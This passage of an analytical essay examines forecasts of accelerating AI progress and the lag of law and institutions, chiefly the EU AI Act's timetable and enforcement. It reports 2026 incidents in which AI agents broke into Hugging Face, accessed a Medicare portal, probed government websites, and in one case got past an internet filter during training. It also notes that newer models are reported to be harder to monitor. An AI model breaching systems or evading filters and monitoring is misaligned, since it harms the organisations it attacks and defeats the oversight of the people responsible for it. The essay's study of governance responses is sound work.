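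Naam gives other explanations for the acceleration. He notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's conclusion is more credible because it saw internal data that Naam and the economists didn't, but readers have to take much of this on trust.

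Even if METR is right, its finding is compatible with a feedback loop that can't sustain itself, because AI can double the pace of research and then give smaller and smaller further gains. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a model in which the feedback is only 0.7 of what a runaway loop needs, yet full automation of AI research would still produce three and a half years of progress in the first year. This is a second-hand account of one set of assumptions, but in general a speed-up can be large without sustaining itself. Overseers would have less time to respond whether or not the acceleration continued indefinitely.

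### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, extends the argument from AI research to science and technology in general. It estimates that the compute available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that a given amount of compute can run about ten times as many equally capable AI systems as it could a year earlier. For example, the price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.04 per million tokens in under three years. Together, these trends increase the amount of research AI could do 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%.

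While AI does little of the world's research, this growth hardly affects the total. But if AI came to contribute as much as all human researchers, one unit each, then a year later people would contribute about 1.04 units and AI 25, so the total would have grown thirteenfold. Forethought concludes that a century of technological progress would probably take less than ten years.

Thirteen times the effort would produce less than thirteen times the progress, because researchers would duplicate one another's work and discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. Forethought accepts that fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less than mathematics. The calculation also depends on both growth rates continuing until AI can replace researchers, and METR's tests of judgement suggest that it can't yet.

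The finding that the loop is still too weak doesn't refute Forethought's conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would accelerate with a fixed amount of compute, whereas Forethought assumes that companies keep buying more. Its conclusion could therefore hold even if AI research never became self-sustaining, as long as investors kept funding those purchases.

Forethought's main concern is that human decisions wouldn't speed up to keep up with faster progress. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. AI advisers might help, but people would still need time to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

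### Plans that depend on the forecast

Suppose a company needs 15 months to build new safeguards and wants them in place before models can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month's work. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, models would reach that level in about 21 months at the slowest of METR's three rates, 14 at the middle rate and 10 at the fastest, so the safeguards would be ready in time only at the slowest rate. If the true starting horizon is 37 hours, the safeguards would be late at all three.

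If progress on real work is as slow as Naam believes, the company may have much more time. It would then have paid for safeguards before it needed them, and they might not suit the systems that eventually arrived.

The company could start work when a model reaches a certain level of ability, whatever the date, but people can disagree about whether a model has reached it. According to Naam, Anthropic has said that it will soon reach a threshold where AI doubles its pace of progress, which implies that it didn't think it had reached that threshold yet. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

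Measuring also takes time. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, it would grow by about 80% during an investigation as long as METR's 11-week one at Anthropic.

The right level for starting work also depends on a forecast. To finish by the time models reach 160 hours, the company must start when they reach 32 hours if the horizon doubles every 196 days, but before they reach 5 hours if it doubles every 89 days. If the company plans for the slower rate and the faster one is correct, the safeguards will be about eight months late. If it could build them in three months, the two starting points would be about 116 and 79 hours, and choosing the wrong forecast would matter much less.

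## Delay in law and other institutions

A company that misjudges the rate of progress can change its plan in a week. A government usually has to consult, draft, bargain and vote before it can require anything, and then it has to hire people who can check whether companies comply. Scholars were studying this lag long before computers existed.

### Lag, dilemma and pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the idea of cultural lag in 1922. He argued that material things, such as machines and factories, usually change before the customs, laws and institutions that people use to live with them, and that people live under rules made for older conditions until the laws catch up.

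One of Ogburn's main examples is industrial accidents. When people worked with simple tools, accidents were rare, and injured workers could reasonably be expected to sue whoever was at fault. By 1913, industrial accidents were killing about 25,000 Americans a year, but in most states the injured still had to sue, and an employer could often avoid paying by showing that a fellow worker had caused the accident. Germany had adopted a compensation scheme in 1884. No American state had one in force before 1910, a delay of at least 26 years, but 42 did by 1921. Ogburn blamed practical obstacles, such as legislatures that met only every two years, and conflicts of interest, since the workers who needed the change were only one of the groups that had to agree to it.

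David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that early in a technology's life, people could control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early technologies are still changing, and that their effects become evident only once people use them widely. The European Environment Agency gives the example of asbestos, which causes cancer so long after exposure that decades of deaths were unavoidable by the time anyone could have stopped its use.

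In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), the law professor Gary Marchant uses the term "pacing problem" for a situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". He argues that many laws are written for a world that stands still, and that legislatures, agencies and courts are themselves getting slower. In 1958, the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon had evidence that at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress didn't update the rule until 1996.

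If a parliament could pass a law within a day of deciding it needed one, this would solve most of Marchant's problem and remove some of Ogburn's obstacles, though workers and employers would still disagree. It wouldn't solve Collingridge's dilemma, because the parliament still wouldn't know early on what the law should contain.

Ogburn's theory also requires someone to decide when a law should have changed, and he admitted that such dates are hard to determine. The sociologist C. Wright Mills later objected that people who talk of lag disguise an opinion about what ought to change as a statement about timing. His warning applies to AI too, since people who say that the law is late often mean that they want a particular law.

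Collingridge's dilemma fits AI only in part. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about time is that a technology has one early period, when control is easy, and one late period, when it is hard. AI developers release new models every few months, so regulators get repeated chances to set conditions on a new model before people depend on it. Some harms also appear within days, unlike those of asbestos. But regulators get no second chance to control a model whose parameters are already public.

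### How late rules add to uncertainty

Anyone who forecasts AI also has to forecast the law, because rules affect which systems companies build. Under the EU's AI Act, developers have extra duties if they train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, unless they can show that it doesn't pose the risks the threshold is meant to capture. To avoid those duties, a developer could stay just below the threshold and make up the difference with a better harness. A forecaster who had extrapolated the growth in training compute would then overestimate the compute and might underestimate what the model could do.

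Late rules also have to cover systems that their authors had never seen. The AI Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the market, but companies were still testing the models involved in several of the worst incidents of 2026. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act doesn't cover such models. An official of the European Commission, the EU's executive, replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but will if a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

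Punto Informatico suggests that this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies. Until a court settles the question, developers can't be sure which precautions the Act requires for a test. If the duties apply only after a model has escaped, they can't prevent the escape.

### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI mainly by use. Software for choosing job applicants would be "high-risk", while most other software would be subject to few or no requirements. This approach didn't suit general-purpose models, which can be used for hiring, writing poems and many other tasks. EU governments had begun to discuss such models before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and they included them in the position they adopted a week later. The European Parliament adopted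 its own version in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on a final one that December.

| Date | Event | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | |
| December 2023 | Governments and Parliament reach a deal | Bargaining, and drafting rules for general-purpose models |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Final drafting and votes |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | Grace period in the Act |
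| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | Grace period in the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) | Late standards and national authorities |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) | Late standards and national authorities |

About 44 months passed between the release of ChatGPT and the start of enforcement. Lawmakers spent 12 of them reaching a deal and 8 completing the law. The other 24, more than half of the delay, were grace periods that lawmakers deliberately included so that companies and regulators could prepare.

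Independent experts wrote a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they are meeting their duties. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, but the experts published it on 10 July, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). That left developers about three weeks to study it before the duties began.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them by 16 and 12 months respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready and that member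 states were late in setting up supervisory authorities.

The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. This makes it easier for companies to plan, but in 2027 they could again face a deadline before the standards are ready.

The postponement also permanently changes which systems the Act's high-risk duties cover. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Hiring software that an employer buys in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, while a rival product launched two months later would have to comply.

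### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect 22 days after OpenAI's agents first broke into Hugging Face. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

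The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One set asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that more than 30 companies sent replies about safety and security, so it isn't clear how many of them had to answer the safety questions.

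In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about attacks by their agents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as the first test of the rules. By late November, the Commission had asked the companies for more detail. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

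More than four months after the break-in, the regulator was still establishing basic facts. Its request for information was neither a fine nor a finding that the company had broken the law. The regulator may have good reason to be careful, since a company could challenge a hasty decision in court. An open letter that Uuk describes urges the EU to go further where necessary, with measures ranging from evaluating models to removing them from the market. The letter adds that the strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves, so the EU needs the means to check their claims about compute and test results.

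The EU has acted faster on a narrower problem. The Digital Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about four months after the Omnibus entered into force, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission was still accepting comments on its draft guidelines for applying the ban, with a deadline in January. Starting the ban without final guidelines was probably easier because it covers a recognisable product, whereas the high-risk rules require companies to assess and manage many kinds of risk.

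### Late reports and later audits

Regulators can't respond to an incident until they hear about it. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

OpenAI discovered the incident in August, when between 44 and 74 of the 84 days had already passed, so it took longer to notice the incident than to report it.

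A strict reporting deadline can shorten only the time between a company discovering an incident and reporting it. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, developers must report incidents to the EU immediately. If Australia had enforced a similar duty, it would have heard about the access between 10 and 40 days sooner, but still at least six weeks after it happened. To shorten the time before discovery, a government would have to require companies to monitor their agents and keep usable records.

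Audits could check whether companies do this. Some US state laws require audits of AI developers, but only from 2028. An auditor could ask why OpenAI took so long to notice the access, which a reporting deadline doesn't address. Starting later gives auditors time to learn the work and developers time to prepare their records, but the first audits will cover models that don't exist yet. Models' time horizon would grow by a factor of about 4 to 20 between December 2026 and January 2028 at the doubling times METR has measured.

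Audits also have a reporting delay because they normally cover a past period. If an auditor visits once a year, a problem that starts the day after a visit could go unreported for a year. Unlike a yearly auditor, the Commission can open an evaluation at any time, but its 36 evaluators can't examine every model closely.

### Companies that paused quickly

Some institutions responded much faster in 2026. On 18 August, about four weeks after linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

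On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. If those incidents prompted the pause, OpenAI took weeks or months to respond rather than five days.

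Companies can act faster than regulators or legislatures because a few executives have the authority to decide, can see the records and can reverse a decision that turns out to be wrong. Before acting, a regulator has to show that it has a legal basis, and a legislature has to find a majority.

But a voluntary pause lasts only as long as the company wants it to, and it doesn't bind competitors. Cash.ch reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, warned that fierce competition could lead companies to release products they hadn't tested enough. The pauses also came after the damage. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board, so the company acted quickly in August only after taking a long time to recognise the problem.

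### When it pays to wait

Lawmakers who act early may regulate the wrong thing. If the EU had passed the Commission's 2021 draft unchanged, its law would have focused on uses of AI just as general-purpose models became the main concern. The compute threshold could also become outdated, because developers now get more of their progress from methods that need little training compute.

How much a mistake costs depends on how quickly lawmakers can correct it. Suppose a government must choose between two rules and knows only that one of them works. If it chooses now, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it studies the problem for a year, it has a 90% chance. When replacing a bad rule takes three years, the expected time without a working rule is:

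- choosing now: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 years
- waiting a year: 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 years

Waiting is slightly better. But if the government could replace a bad rule in one year, choosing now would mean an average of half a year without a good rule, compared with 1.1 years for waiting. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest where laws are hardest to change. The calculation assumes that a year without a rule does the same harm whenever it occurs, and that the harm can be repaired. If a single accident could be catastrophic, the government has more reason to act early, even if it expects to revise the rule.

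Collingridge used similar reasoning when he recommended making decisions that people could correct later. Genus and Stirling also list keeping several technical options open among his remedies, and they note that a system of many small units leaves people more choices than a system of a few very large ones. For example, a hospital that can switch between AI models could stop using one that a regulator restricts. If a hospital's software works with only one model, the regulator will be under pressure not to restrict that model.

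Some delay is also a political choice. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law in about eight months, compared with about 40 for the original Act. The Omnibus was a much simpler law, but its speed suggests that EU institutions can move quickly when enough governments want the same thing and a deadline is close. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU has so far failed to persuade President Trump to support global AI rules, and a faster procedure wouldn't help much when a government doesn't want the rules.

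### Rules designed to change

Lawmakers can try to write rules that need less revision, for example by tying duties to what a model can do. If a law required certain safeguards once a model passed a test of hacking ability, nobody would have to amend it when better models appeared. Automatic triggers can be fast. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading within moments of a sharp price move. But an exchange always knows the price of a share, whereas a developer and an outside evaluator can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic and METR seem to have done. Settling the question can take months.

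The AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities because developers can estimate it before training starts. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, which should save years if it acts in time, though no one has yet shown that it will. A threshold based on tests would measure capabilities more directly, but regulators would need enough staff to repeat the tests or would have to trust the developers' results.

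Another approach is to set dates for reviewing a law. Marchant gives the example of California, which in 1990 ordered carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles from the 1998 model year and arranged to review the programme every two years. The reviews let the state adjust as it learned what carmakers could do, but they also led to repeated delays and revisions, and gave companies a reason to act strategically in the hope of weaker rules.

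Legislators can also ignore the date when a law is due for renewal. Marchant cites a 2008 finding that every US environmental statute was overdue for renewal by Congress. A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators, because the law expires if they do nothing. This could be dangerous for AI safety rules, since a divided parliament might let them lapse.

Standing expert bodies can help regulators understand new developments without waiting for an inquiry. The EU has a scientific panel of 60 experts for this purpose. Virkkunen called a meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026, and Punto Informatico reports that the AI Office followed the panel's advice in the questions it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic that month. This is modest evidence that the panel helped the Commission act quickly once the panel met. But the meeting was 90 days after the break-in at Hugging Face, and nobody can say how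 long the Commission would have taken without the panel.

Expert bodies also take time to set up. The Advisory Forum, through which companies and civil society groups advise on the Act, held only its second meeting on 16 November 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force. By then, AI agents had already attacked systems in several countries. Uuk reports that at the meeting the Forum elected its co-chairs, adopted its rules of procedure and discussed agents as a possible topic for future work.

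An expert panel can help a regulator understand an incident faster, and a capability trigger can help it decide faster. Neither would have helped the Australian government learn about the Medicare portal sooner, because OpenAI itself didn't know. In its first safety questions, the AI Office asked developers how they monitor models in use, so it has at least begun to look at the delay before a developer learns of an incident.
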